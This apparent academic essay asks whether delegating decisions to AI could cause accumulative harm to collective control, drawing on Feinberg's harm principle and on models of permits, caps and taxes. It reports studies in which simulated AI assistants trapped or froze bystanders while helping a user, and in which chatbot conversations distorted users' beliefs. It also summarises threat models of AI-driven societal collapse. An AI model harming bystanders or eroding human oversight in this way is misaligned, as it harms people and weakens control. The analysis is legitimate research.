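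Another candidate is political standing, or being someone whose judgement counts. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi reject Feinberg's equation of harm with setbacks to interests and define it through needs. On their view, to harm a living being is to damage the capacities by which it meets its needs, or to create conditions that hinder those capacities. Citizens need two capacities that John Rawls called moral powers, the ability to judge what is just and the ability to form their own idea of a good life. On this account, anything that impairs "the full and informed exercise" of these powers harms citizens.

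By this standard, laws too complex for anyone to follow without an AI system would probably do harm, since people can't make an informed judgement about rules they don't understand. Merely disliking being governed by machines would not count, because McLeod and colleagues distinguish needs from attitudes. It is less clear whether a citizen is harmed if she understands the rules but can do nothing about them. She can still judge them unjust, but whether she can fully exercise the power of judgement depends on whether full exercise includes acting on her verdict with others.

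Each voter among thirty million has almost no individual influence to lose, so the best candidate for the interest harmed by losing collective control is one that people share. In the early 1970s Feinberg counted damage to public institutions as a kind of harm alongside injury to individuals, with offences such as tax evasion and contempt of court in mind. Everyone who lives under a set of institutions has a stake in someone being able to correct them, just as everyone in a town has a stake in its fire brigade, even if they never call it.

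People can share this interest even if they don't enjoy politics and automated government isn't bad at present. A rule that is fair today may become unfair when the population ages or a new disease appears. The weakness of this candidate is that it makes control matter mainly for its results. If automated institutions reliably corrected their own mistakes, and did so better than voters ever had, people might lose control without any setback to this interest.

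People who remain prosperous but powerless have suffered a setback unless they can be confident that their institutions will go on treating them well. It is hard to see where they could get that confidence, since checking the institutions takes the knowledge and authority they have given up. Even if they had it, they would have lost political standing. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Few people would say that these artistic gains make up for the loss of self-government.

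### Consent, abstainers and people not yet born

Feinberg accepted the old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person who freely consents. If everyone delegated willingly, nobody seems to have a complaint.

Whether losing collective control harms people who themselves delegate decisions to AI depends on what they agreed to. A man who lets an AI system manage his pension has consented to that arrangement and its risks. He has not consented to everyone else doing the same, any more than a driver with asthma has consented to smog. He can still complain about the combined effect, though his complaint is weaker than that of someone who delegates nothing, because he contributed to it. A bank that automates to keep up with its rivals is in a similar position. Its choice is still voluntary, because if ordinary competition made choices involuntary, very few business decisions would be voluntary.

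Consent may also have limits when the result is irreversible. Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". A population that permanently gave away its power to decide would be doing something similar. The comparison is imperfect because people who delegate gradually may never face a single, deliberate choice to give up their freedom, as the man selling himself does.

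People who don't delegate their decisions to AI have a better complaint. A woman who makes her own decisions still lives under the same courts and ministries as everybody else, and she can't opt out of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect abstaining to become harder, until people can't take part in some areas of life without AI, much as they now need a lawyer in court.

The abstainer loses her share in making rules that others will enforce against her. One could object that we often lose things through other people's lawful choices, and that someone who loves handwritten letters has no claim against friends who switch to email. But he loses only a pleasure, and he keeps his say in the rules he must follow. The majority also cannot simply consent on the abstainer's behalf. If a parliament votes to automate the courts, the losing side normally cannot claim that the vote wronged them, partly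 because they can try to reverse it after the next election. A permanent transfer of control removes that chance, and if control is lost through thousands of separate decisions, there may not have been a vote at all.

We can wrong people who are not yet born, even though they can't consent to anything. A company that buries poison where a school will stand in fifty years wrongs the pupils, although none of them exists yet. The main difficulty is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Mass automation would change where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Many people alive in 2150 would never have existed without it. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, mass automation doesn't harm these people as long as their lives are worth living.

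McLeod and colleagues' proposed definition of harm may avoid this problem, because it depends on whether conditions hinder people from developing the capacities they need. But the argument can also rest on today's young children instead of the unborn. They already exist, have agreed to nothing, and would live with the result for longer than the adults who chose it.

It is still not clear who wrongs them. The first manager to install an AI system for good reasons hardly wronged them. A government is a more plausible wrongdoer if it saw the means of reversal disappearing and could reasonably have preserved them. If that does not satisfy Feinberg's definition, we can use the earlier revision of his account, which lets a serious setback justify a rule even before anyone has done wrong.

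## How acts of delegation add up

To protect collective control by capping delegation, a government would need to know how individual acts of delegation add up to a loss of that control. This was easy for the lake because a tonne of waste did the same damage whichever factory it came from, scientists could work out how many tonnes the water could absorb, and one owner's discharge gave the others no reason to discharge more. None of this clearly holds for delegation to AI. Delegation may also be harder to undo than pollution, and some acts of delegation do harm on their own.

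### Unlike decisions

Suppose one court lets an AI system correct the spelling in its judgments, and another lets one decide criminal sentences. A register of AI use would list each court once, though only the second has given up anything that matters to the public. Counting delegated decisions instead of courts would be even more misleading. If a court delegated 10,000 spelling corrections and 20 sentencing decisions a week, then returned the sentencing to its judges, its total would fall by only 0.2 per cent.

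Regulators of greenhouse gases face a milder version of this problem. Methane warms the planet much more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so they count a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This works because both gases have the same kind of effect and scientists can measure it. A conversion rate between spelling corrections and prison sentences would have to reflect how much each decision matters and how easily people can contest it, and no instrument can measure either.

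One measurable factor is how much an AI system decides for itself. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, rated this from 1 to 5 for conversations with Claude in the June edition of its Economic Index. Calculations and translations scored lowest because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored high because they can be made in many ways. The scale doesn't measure how much depended on Claude's choices, so a calculation that determines someone's pension can score lower than a game with no serious consequences.

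The effect of one act of delegation depends on which others accompany it, so even a perfect conversion rate would not make the total reliable. If a benefits office automates its claims but the tribunal above it does not, a claimant can still put her case to a person. If only the tribunal automates, the office still has caseworkers who know what a sound decision looks like. When both automate, she loses both safeguards, so the second act reduces human control more than it would have alone. Which institutions delegate can therefore matter a great deal.

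### Finding the threshold

Scientists who want to know how much waste a lake can absorb can sample the water, test the waste on fish and study lakes already ruined by waste. No country is known to have lost collective control by delegating to AI, so researchers have no comparable case to study. Each institution might have its own threshold for delegation, a whole society might have one, or control might decline steadily without any threshold. In the last case, the first step of the argument for permits would fail, because even a little delegation would reduce control. A cap on delegation would then be a compromise between that loss and the benefits, as limits on fine particles already are.

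*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that bypass human judgement because it is slow. Their staff then lose the ability to judge, which makes further delegation look more sensible. Below a critical level of human capacity, rebuilding it takes more resources than the institutions are willing to commit. The simulated institutions reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as a procedure for contesting decisions.

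Those figures depend on equations and a critical level that Sahoo chose, so they are not forecasts. The more useful idea is that the threshold may depend on what people can still do rather than on how much they have delegated. Two countries could each delegate 60 per cent of their decisions, but one might keep its officials in practice while the other dismissed them. A cap on the delegated share would treat both countries the same.

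### One act leading to another

Unlike car exhaust, delegating decisions to AI can spread from one contributor to the next. A bank may automate its lending to keep up with a rival, and a firm whose AI system negotiates with suppliers in seconds gives those suppliers a reason to automate their side too. Within an office, delegation may also spread as people get used to it.

Some evidence suggests that delegation becomes a habit. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and they do so more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may be because they come to trust the tool, but the tool also improved, and users who disliked delegating may have stopped using it.

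Safeguards may also encourage delegation. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed organisations about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Some organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 54 per cent of this group were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 per cent of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46 and 24 per cent. The survey cannot show that the controls made organisations more willing to delegate, but that would be a reasonable response to having them.

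An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters for a cap. Let *x* be the share of a country's important decisions that people have delegated, and suppose that in each period it grows by

0.5 · *x* · (1 − *x*).

Growth depends on *x* because existing delegation creates pressure for more, and on 1 − *x* because people can delegate only what they have not yet delegated. If *x* starts at 0.20, it grows by 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.08 in the first period, to 0.28. Suppose also that collective control fails at 0.60 and that regulators' figures are always two periods old.

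| Period | Actual share | Share regulators see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 0.28 | – |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The country crosses the line in period 4, when the regulators' latest figure is 0.38 and they seem to have plenty of room. They first see a figure above 0.60 in period 6, when the true share is 0.84. To freeze delegation at 0.50, they would have to act in period 3, when their latest figure is 0.28. A minister would then be telling banks to stop while the published figure was less than half the dangerous level, and the banks would probably object.

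Old figures do little harm in the case of the lake. The 200 factories discharge 2,000 tonnes this year, the same as two years ago. If one new factory opened each year, a two-year-old figure would be only 20 tonnes too low. A new factory would not cause two more to open the next year, and an inspector who doubted the figure could test the water.

The results of this illustration depend on its assumptions. If the growth factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the country crosses the line in period 8, when regulators see 0.51. Regulators who knew the equation could correct for the delay, but nobody knows the equation for a real country, or whether one exists.

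Delegation does not always grow. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Part of the fall may reflect different respondents or abandoned plans, but a model in which the share can only rise cannot explain it. Individuals hold back too. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) were often happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted to stay involved or keep the final decision. It is unclear whether they would still want this if their competitors did not.

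### Taking decisions back

A river may clear of pollution within weeks, while some of the carbon dioxide from a car stays in the air for centuries. A new act of delegation is easier to undo than either. An office can switch off the software and return claims to the caseworker who decided them last month. In EY's survey, 65 per cent of respondents said they could halt an agent or withdraw its access immediately.

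Taking a decision back, though, means both stopping the agent and having somebody make the decision instead. Suppose a benefits office has 100 trained caseworkers when it automates, needs 60 to manage without the software, and does not replace staff who leave. If 10 per cent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, it has 66 after four years and 59 after five. During the fifth year it loses the ability to take its decisions back, although it has delegated nothing new since the first year.

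The lake can absorb 1,000 tonnes of discharge a year indefinitely, but a steady level of delegation can become dangerous over time because the skills it displaces go on disappearing. Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison, since constant emissions keep raising the amount in the air. If delegation works like this, a cap on the delegated share would only postpone the loss of skills unless the office also kept training people.

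How quickly skills disappear is uncertain. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those who most often handed over whole tasks reported learning as much as everyone else, and were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. This is mildly reassuring, but as Anthropic points out, people assessed themselves, and their skills could erode while they believed they were learning. Computing and mathematical jobs also made up about 30 per cent of the sample, compared with 4 per cent of American employment, so the results are not evidence that a ministry, for example, could still run its pension system by hand.

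### Single acts that do harm

Feinberg's argument for permits does not apply to contributions that are harmful by themselves. Some acts of delegation are harmful by themselves, as when an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit claim. Others do harm less obviously, by helping one person at another's expense.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated small grids with walls and boxes, where a simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards their own goals. An AI assistant could move the boxes. The researchers trained it to help the user, and nothing that happened to the bystander affected its reward.

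They measured the bystander's control by how much her moves determined what happened next:

control = *I*(her next moves; the resulting state | the present state),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another. Suppose she makes a single move, up, down, left or right, with equal probability. If each takes her to a different square, her control is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, both of those moves leave her where she is, and her control falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes surround her, it is zero. The experiments looked three moves ahead and added up her control over a whole run. They counted her as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

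The researchers trained some assistants to keep the user's options open and others to infer the user's goal and help him reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost control, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Keep the user's options open | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
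| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Others left her trapped in a corner, because freeing her did nothing for the user. The goal-inferring assistants that could freeze her did so whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect these assistants treated her movements as noise that made his goal harder to pursue.

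The middling percentages are hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition any drop in control counts, however small, so a rate near 50 per cent could mean only that helping the user is about as likely to raise the bystander's control as to lower it, though chance cannot explain 96 per cent. The gap between 27 and 96 per cent in the last row is the most informative result, because it shows that the harm depended on the assistant's goal as well as its power. In a further test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the bystander's control as well as the user's. Among 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost control, she gained it in 52 per cent and there was no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer of his goals.

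A five-by-five grid is very different from an office, and the simulated bystander could not complain or fight back. Still, the researchers' everyday example is plausible. A manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, and her colleagues can no longer arrange their own work. Feinberg might call this a setback to their interests but not a wrong, since she was entitled to book the rooms. An assistant that froze real people in place would certainly wrong them. The state could forbid that under the ordinary harm principle, and nobody would propose permits for a limited amount of it.

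A person who delegates can also lose control over her own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or take over actions that ought to express her values. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a comparison with human raters, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

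Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Another 0.018 per cent showed signs that a user had acted against her own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and regretting it at once. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 such cases daily. The true number may be higher, because most people who regret a message probably do not tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

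Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users or in which users leave ratings. Users rated conversations with such risks above average, but below average when they already regretted an action. People may therefore feel no immediate discomfort that would lead them to delegate less.

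This harm is aggregative in Feinberg's terms, like the harm done by guns, because an auditor could in principle pick out the few bad conversations. It falls mainly on a user who asked for the help, so the harm principle gives the state no reason to coerce her, although it might justify rules for the company. Many such conversations could still contribute to an accumulative harm if people lost the habit of judging public questions for themselves. A study that rates conversations one at a time cannot detect this accumulative harm. It would also miss an engineer who used Claude to automate a bank's loan approvals, because the first model discarded purely technical work.

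### Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk

Writers on AI also use "accumulative" in a different sense from Feinberg's. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some triggering event causes it to collapse.

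Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, hackers break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust what they hear, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society might have recovered from the same blackout.

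This process differs from Feinberg's, although the paper makes them sound alike by comparing it to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The contributions in Feinberg's account are all of one kind and each is innocent or nearly so, while the disruptions Kasirzadeh describes are of different kinds and most are already harmful. A state can justify forbidding identity theft or the design of a deadlier virus without a theory of accumulation. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires a triggering event, whereas smog makes people ill without one.

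In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide systemic risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones, and count the concentration of power and human "enfeeblement" among the accumulative ones. They stress that such risks can arise without any AI system behaving badly, and that many parties share responsibility for them. This brings their use of "accumulative" closer to Feinberg's, though they use the term to classify dangers rather than to decide whom the state may restrain.

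A society could lose collective control in Feinberg's sense, through many acts that each do little or no harm, without suffering the kind of catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes. The power would stay on and the shops would stay full. So evidence that AI makes societies fragile does not by itself show that harm from ordinary delegation adds up as it does with pollution, even though writers call both kinds of harm "accumulative".

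Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that crises now spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The paper describes factors to consider when setting a critical threshold, such as expert opinion and past trends, but does not propose one.

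### How much people have delegated

EY's survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, published in December 2026, is among the newest evidence on how much organisations delegate to AI agents. Of these leaders, 41 per cent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21 per cent of organisations and sign and carry out contracts at 19 per cent. Only 6 per cent had the full set of controls that EY recommends. In the previous year, 99 per cent reported at least one problem or near miss that someone had to step in and fix, but EY did not ask how serious these were.

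Other surveys suggest that firms are much more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Both sets of figures could be right, because the surveys covered different organisations and a leader might truthfully say yes to EY because of one pilot project in one department. Neither set supports a confident statement about how much of the economy depends on delegated decisions.

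Records of use avoid the vagueness of survey questions, but they cover only one company's products. Anthropic found that Claude decided more for itself in Claude Code than in ordinary chat or in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. The difference averaged 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two thirds of it came from people delegating more within the same tasks, and the rest from their using Claude Code for different ones. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but a single human instruction in Claude Code. In the March edition of the index, however, Anthropic (2026) reported that collaborative use had become slightly more common between November 2025 and February 2026.

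These figures do not estimate *x*, the share of a country's important decisions that people have delegated. A survey of firms counts those that permit delegation in at least some of their work, and usage records count conversations regardless of what depends on them. The figures also do not show whether human review is effective. In EY's survey, 52 per cent of respondents said that they used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents, but people monitoring agents in real time can still miss mistakes.

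*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI companies disclose how far they let AI agents run their research, and which decisions they will never delegate. It suggests that a company test whether staff really make those decisions by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' genuine ones and reporting how many the staff reject. Rejecting 45 out of 50 would show that their review was worth something, but if they rejected only five, the company would have delegated the decisions even if its rules prohibited it.

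A test like this would also suit a benefits office or a bank, but it measures only whether people can spot an AI system's bad decisions, not whether they could do the work without the system. To find that out, a benefits office would have to switch the system off for a week or two and let its staff decide the claims.

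## Whether delegation to AI could be rationed

To follow Feinberg's preference for permits, a government would have to limit total delegation across an industry or country and share out what it allowed. Governments have rationed some pollutants this way and banned others outright. Those cases show what rationing delegation would require and when rationing is the wrong approach.

### What permits need

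The best-known permit scheme, which the US Congress created in 1990, limits sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power stations that causes acid rain. Each permit covers one ton. The law itself set the cap at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. The government gave most permits away free, in proportion to the fuel each station had burned in the mid-1980s, which made the scheme easier for the industry to accept. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously. For each ton not covered by a permit, the owner paid a $2,000 fine and forfeited one permit the next year.

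The scheme also let any ton replace any other. An owner who could clean up cheaply could sell her spare permits to a station hundreds of miles away without changing the total.

Power stations emitted about 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and about 10 million in 2004, although they generated about a quarter more electricity from coal in 2004. By 2010 emissions had fallen to about 5 million tons, well under the cap. The permits caused only part of this fall. Cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for stations in the Midwest, and in the later years stricter rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the reduction. Estimates of how much trading reduced costs, compared with less flexible rules, range from about 15 to about 90 per cent.

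The cap was probably too high, since later research on fine particles suggested that the health benefits of the cuts far exceeded their cost. Myers and Guth, in *The Cumulative Impacts Problem*, regard such schemes as a clear example of a standard that can hold back ever-growing damage, but warn that existing economic interests may push the cap too high to protect the environment.

Letting any ton replace any other was also a simplification, because the damage depends on where the acid rain falls. Rowell (2012), in *Allocating Pollution*, shows that this problem is common. Harm often does not rise in proportion to exposure, so the same total can do more or less damage depending on how it is spread among people. The air in most American homes contains 0.5 to 5 parts per million of carbon monoxide, which does no measurable harm until it reaches about 35. Ten households breathing 4 parts per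 million each would suffer no measurable harm, but if one breathed 40 and the others none, people in that household might be harmed even though the total is the same.

### When governments chose zero

Governments took a different course with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries to halve their use. Within five years its members had agreed to phase CFCs out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere, with exemptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even small emissions build up. Manufacturers had also found substitutes, so eliminating CFCs cost much less than people had feared.

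Leaded petrol was also banned, but regulators rationed the lead first, so a ration can be a step towards a ban as well as an alternative to one. Scientists know of no safe level of lead in a child's blood, and engines can run without lead. In the 1980s the American government cut the permitted amount from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 and let refineries trade rights to add lead during the reduction, which gave the slower ones time to refit. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

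Substitutes matter for delegation too. Those for CFCs got better and cheaper every year, but the substitutes for an AI system that decides benefit claims are trained caseworkers, and there may be fewer of them every year. If a government waits for better evidence before it restricts delegation, restriction may become much more expensive.

### A limit or a price

A government that wants less of an activity, but not none, can cap the quantity or put a price on it through a tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better. If the government knew exactly what cutting back would cost, the choice would not matter, because it could find the tax that produced the quantity it wanted. When it doesn't know, a cap leaves the cost uncertain and a tax leaves the quantity uncertain. Under Weitzman's rule, the government should then use a cap if the damage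 from each further unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding it, and a tax if the cost rises more steeply.

The lake can absorb 1,000 tonnes a year and receives 2,000. Suppose the cost of cleaning each tonne rises steadily as the factories clean more, and the agency expects the thousandth tonne to cost £200. The agency can cap total discharges at 1,000 tonnes or charge £200 for each tonne discharged.

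| Policy | Cleaning costs what the agency expects | Cleaning costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes discharged | 1,000 tonnes discharged, and the last tonne costs £400 to clean |
| Charge of £200 a tonne | 1,000 tonnes discharged | 1,500 tonnes discharged |

If people fall ill once the lake receives more than 1,000 tonnes, the cap is the better choice, because the charge fails badly in the last column. But if there is no threshold and every tonne does £200 of damage, the cap makes the factories spend £150,000 cleaning 500 extra tonnes (an average of £300 each) to prevent £100,000 of damage.

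The damage from losing collective control may jump once people can no longer take decisions back, which would favour a cap if the government knew fairly precisely where that point was. Suppose it knows only that control fails somewhere between 40 and 90 per cent of important decisions, with every point equally likely. Before delegation reaches 40 per cent, the government would estimate that each percentage point between 40 and 90 adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The expected damage then rises at a steady rate, so Weitzman's rule favours a price. If research narrowed the range to between 60 and 62 per cent, the rule would favour a cap. A cautious government might still prefer a cap in the first case, because it could not reverse a loss of control by raising a price that had been set too low.

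### Looking for a unit

To cap or tax delegation, a government has to count something. The number of decisions delegated means little because decisions differ so much in importance, and organisations can rearrange their work to suit whatever the government counts.

| Unit | How an organisation could get round it |
|---|---|
| Delegated decisions | Replace 10,000 loan decisions with one decision to adopt a scoring rule |
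| Staff posts | Keep people on the payroll with nothing to decide |
| Share of an agency's caseload | Give the staff the easy cases and the AI system the hard ones |

The first problem with rationing delegated decisions is counting them, because nobody can say where one decision ends and the next begins. A bank's managers could approve a scoring rule once, call that the decision, and describe everything the software does afterwards as arithmetic. They would have a point, since people have always made rules to avoid deciding each case. A bank could also put a clerk's name on every approval, and the software's logs would show that she opened each file without showing whether she thought about it.

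Staff posts are easier to count, and tax offices already count them. But the number of posts is a poor measure of how much judgment staff exercise. A lender required to keep 200 loan officers could have them answer the telephone instead of assessing loans, and the requirement would not constrain a new lender that had never employed any. If the government instead required a minimum number of officers per thousand loans, it would have to set that number for each kind of lending and revise it whenever genuine improvements in the work reduced the staff needed.

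The most promising unit for rationing delegation is a share of the caseload, provided that the manager doesn't choose the cases. Suppose a benefits office must have its staff decide half of its 100,000 claims a year. A manager in a hurry would give the staff 50,000 routine renewals, and within a few years none of them could handle a disputed disability claim. If the office assigned cases by lottery instead, the staff would get the same mixture of cases as the AI system.

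With the lottery, the office can also work out what the share should be. Suppose it needs 60 competent caseworkers to manage without the software, and each must decide 200 claims a year to stay in practice. Then people must decide 12,000 claims, and the AI system may decide the other 88,000. These figures are invented, but an office could find its own by running regular trials without the software. This comes close to the permits Feinberg had in mind, because it limits a useful activity to a level somebody can justify without destroying its benefits.

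Rationing works within a single agency because the claims are fairly similar and one employer controls all of them. Outside a single agency, it soon fails. Suppose a country has ten such offices, each with 100 caseworkers, and an office needs 60 of them to be able to take its decisions back. If software replaces 400 of the 1,000 caseworkers and every office loses 40, all ten offices could take their decisions back. If four offices lose everybody instead, only six could. If software replaces 500 and every office loses 50, none could, but if five offices lose everybody instead, the other five still could.

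Rowell's observation about exposure therefore applies to delegation. A national total of 500 lost posts could leave half the offices competent or none of them. Dividing the losses equally produces the worse result, even though it looks obviously fair. A scheme that let one office's reduction make up for another's would not account for this difference at all.

### Who would set the cap, and who would hold the permits

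Congress set the sulphur dioxide cap, and a legislature seems the right body to cap delegation too, since everyone has a stake in collective control. It would need experts to tell it how much was being delegated. If those experts relied on AI systems to collect and interpret the figures, the cap would rest on the kind of judgment it was supposed to protect. So the regulator and the parliamentary staff who check its work should be among the first to keep people who can do the job without AI.

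The legislature would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Myers and Guth describe most American environmental law as permitting damage unless a regulator can show that the benefits of protection outweigh the costs. Doubt about those benefits therefore helps whoever is doing the damage, which gives industry a reason to spread doubt. Under such a rule, a government would rarely restrict delegation, because the evidence about thresholds is so poor. The opposite rule, that nobody may delegate until they prove it safe, would stop much harmless automation, because the same poor evidence would make safety hard to prove.

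Myers and Guth point to the American air quality standards as a better model. The federal government first sets a level for each pollutant that protects health, regardless of cost. The states then decide which sources must cut back to reach it, and they may consider cost when they do. For delegation, a legislature could first list what people must remain able to do, such as run the courts for a month without software, and let each institution find the cheapest way to meet those requirements. The legislature would not have to decide how much delegation is too much.

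Trading permits could also concentrate automation in one firm. Suppose 100 lenders each receive a permit to automate a fifth of their lending, and the largest bank buys enough permits from the others to automate all of its own. Industry-wide automation is no higher, and the small lenders have been paid to keep their loan officers, which is in some ways a good result. But the bank with the most borrowers now has nobody who can tell whether its refusals are sound. A rich buyer of sulphur permits can also do concentrated damage, but owning a large chimney doesn't give the buyer power over people the way running a large bank does.

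A government could let lenders trade permits only up to a ceiling, so that no lender automated more than, say, 40 per cent of its decisions. It should certainly forbid trade between different kinds of institution. Otherwise a court with a long backlog might buy a haulage firm's spare permits and hand its sentencing to an AI system, without changing the total on the register.

### When the activity moves abroad

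Delegation to AI is easier to move abroad than pollution of a lake, because a lender can send its loan applications to software in another country. A government can reduce this problem by basing the rule on whom the decision affects. European data protection law already does this for many foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Competition is harder to deal with. If a foreign manufacturer lets AI systems run its purchasing, pricing and hiring, it may undersell firms that keep managers for those tasks. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Customs officers could test a cylinder of gas for CFCs, but they cannot tell from inspecting a bicycle whether a manager or an AI system set its price.

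On the other hand, delegation harms other countries less directly than carbon dioxide does. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms everybody, wherever it is emitted. If one country's citizens lose control of their courts, the neighbours are affected indirectly, mostly through trade and military rivalry. A country can therefore gain something by acting alone, which is rarely true of climate policy. The gain is most secure in institutions that have no foreign competitors, such as benefits offices, which can't lose claimants to cheaper offices overseas.

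### Taxing automation

Politicians and executives have proposed taxes on automation more often than caps. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations. Earlier that year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models could go to the government. Both proposals were mainly about jobs and incomes.

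A tax on revenue is easy to collect because companies already count revenue. But it is a poor way to limit the loss of control, because the price of an AI product has little to do with how much control people give up by using it. If a film studio spent millions on generated scenery and a court spent a few thousand on software that recommends sentences, nearly all of the tax would come from the studio's spending. A tax on each worker whom AI replaces would match the loss of control more closely, but the tax office would have to know how many people a firm would have employed without AI, which it could not determine for a firm that opened last year.

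Taxes also give the state a financial interest in what it taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear governments that draw their money from AI instead of from working citizens, and a large automation tax would move a government in that direction. Spending the revenue on training caseworkers and loan officers would help, because it would rebuild the human capacity that delegation erodes. A government could also begin, without restricting anyone, by removing any tax rules that make software cheaper than staff.

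A labour contract comes closest to a working cap. In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year agreement that bars fully automated terminals and equipment. Anyone can see whether a crane has an operator, and the union could close the ports if employers broke the agreement. Bank customers have no comparable way to monitor their bank's software or punish the bank.

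### Making everyone liable for the excess

Even if nobody can measure individual contributions, the state may still be able to limit the total harm. In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat (2005) propose a rule for cases where the authorities can verify the total harm but not each contributor's share. The state sets a target for the total, and if the harm exceeds it, each contributor is liable for the entire excess.

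Suppose five factories each do harm worth 150, and each could reduce its harm by 50 at a cost of 25. Each reduction is worth more than it costs, so the best total harm is 500. Cooter and Porat's reasoning gives the following results under three rules.

| Each factory owes | Saving from cutting its own harm by 50 | Does it cut? | What it then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the total harm | 10 | No, because cutting costs 25 | 150 |
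| The total harm | 50 | Yes | 500 |
| The excess over 500 | 50 | Yes | 0 |

Splitting the bill equally doesn't work, though it looks fair, because each owner bears the full cost of her own cleaning and gets back only a fifth of the benefit if there are five factories, or a hundredth if there are a hundred. Charging each owner for the total harm restores the incentive, but an owner who did harm of 100 owes 500, so many would close. It also rewards owners for colluding to cut harm more than is worthwhile. Charging each owner for the excess keeps the incentive, and nobody pays if there is no excess.

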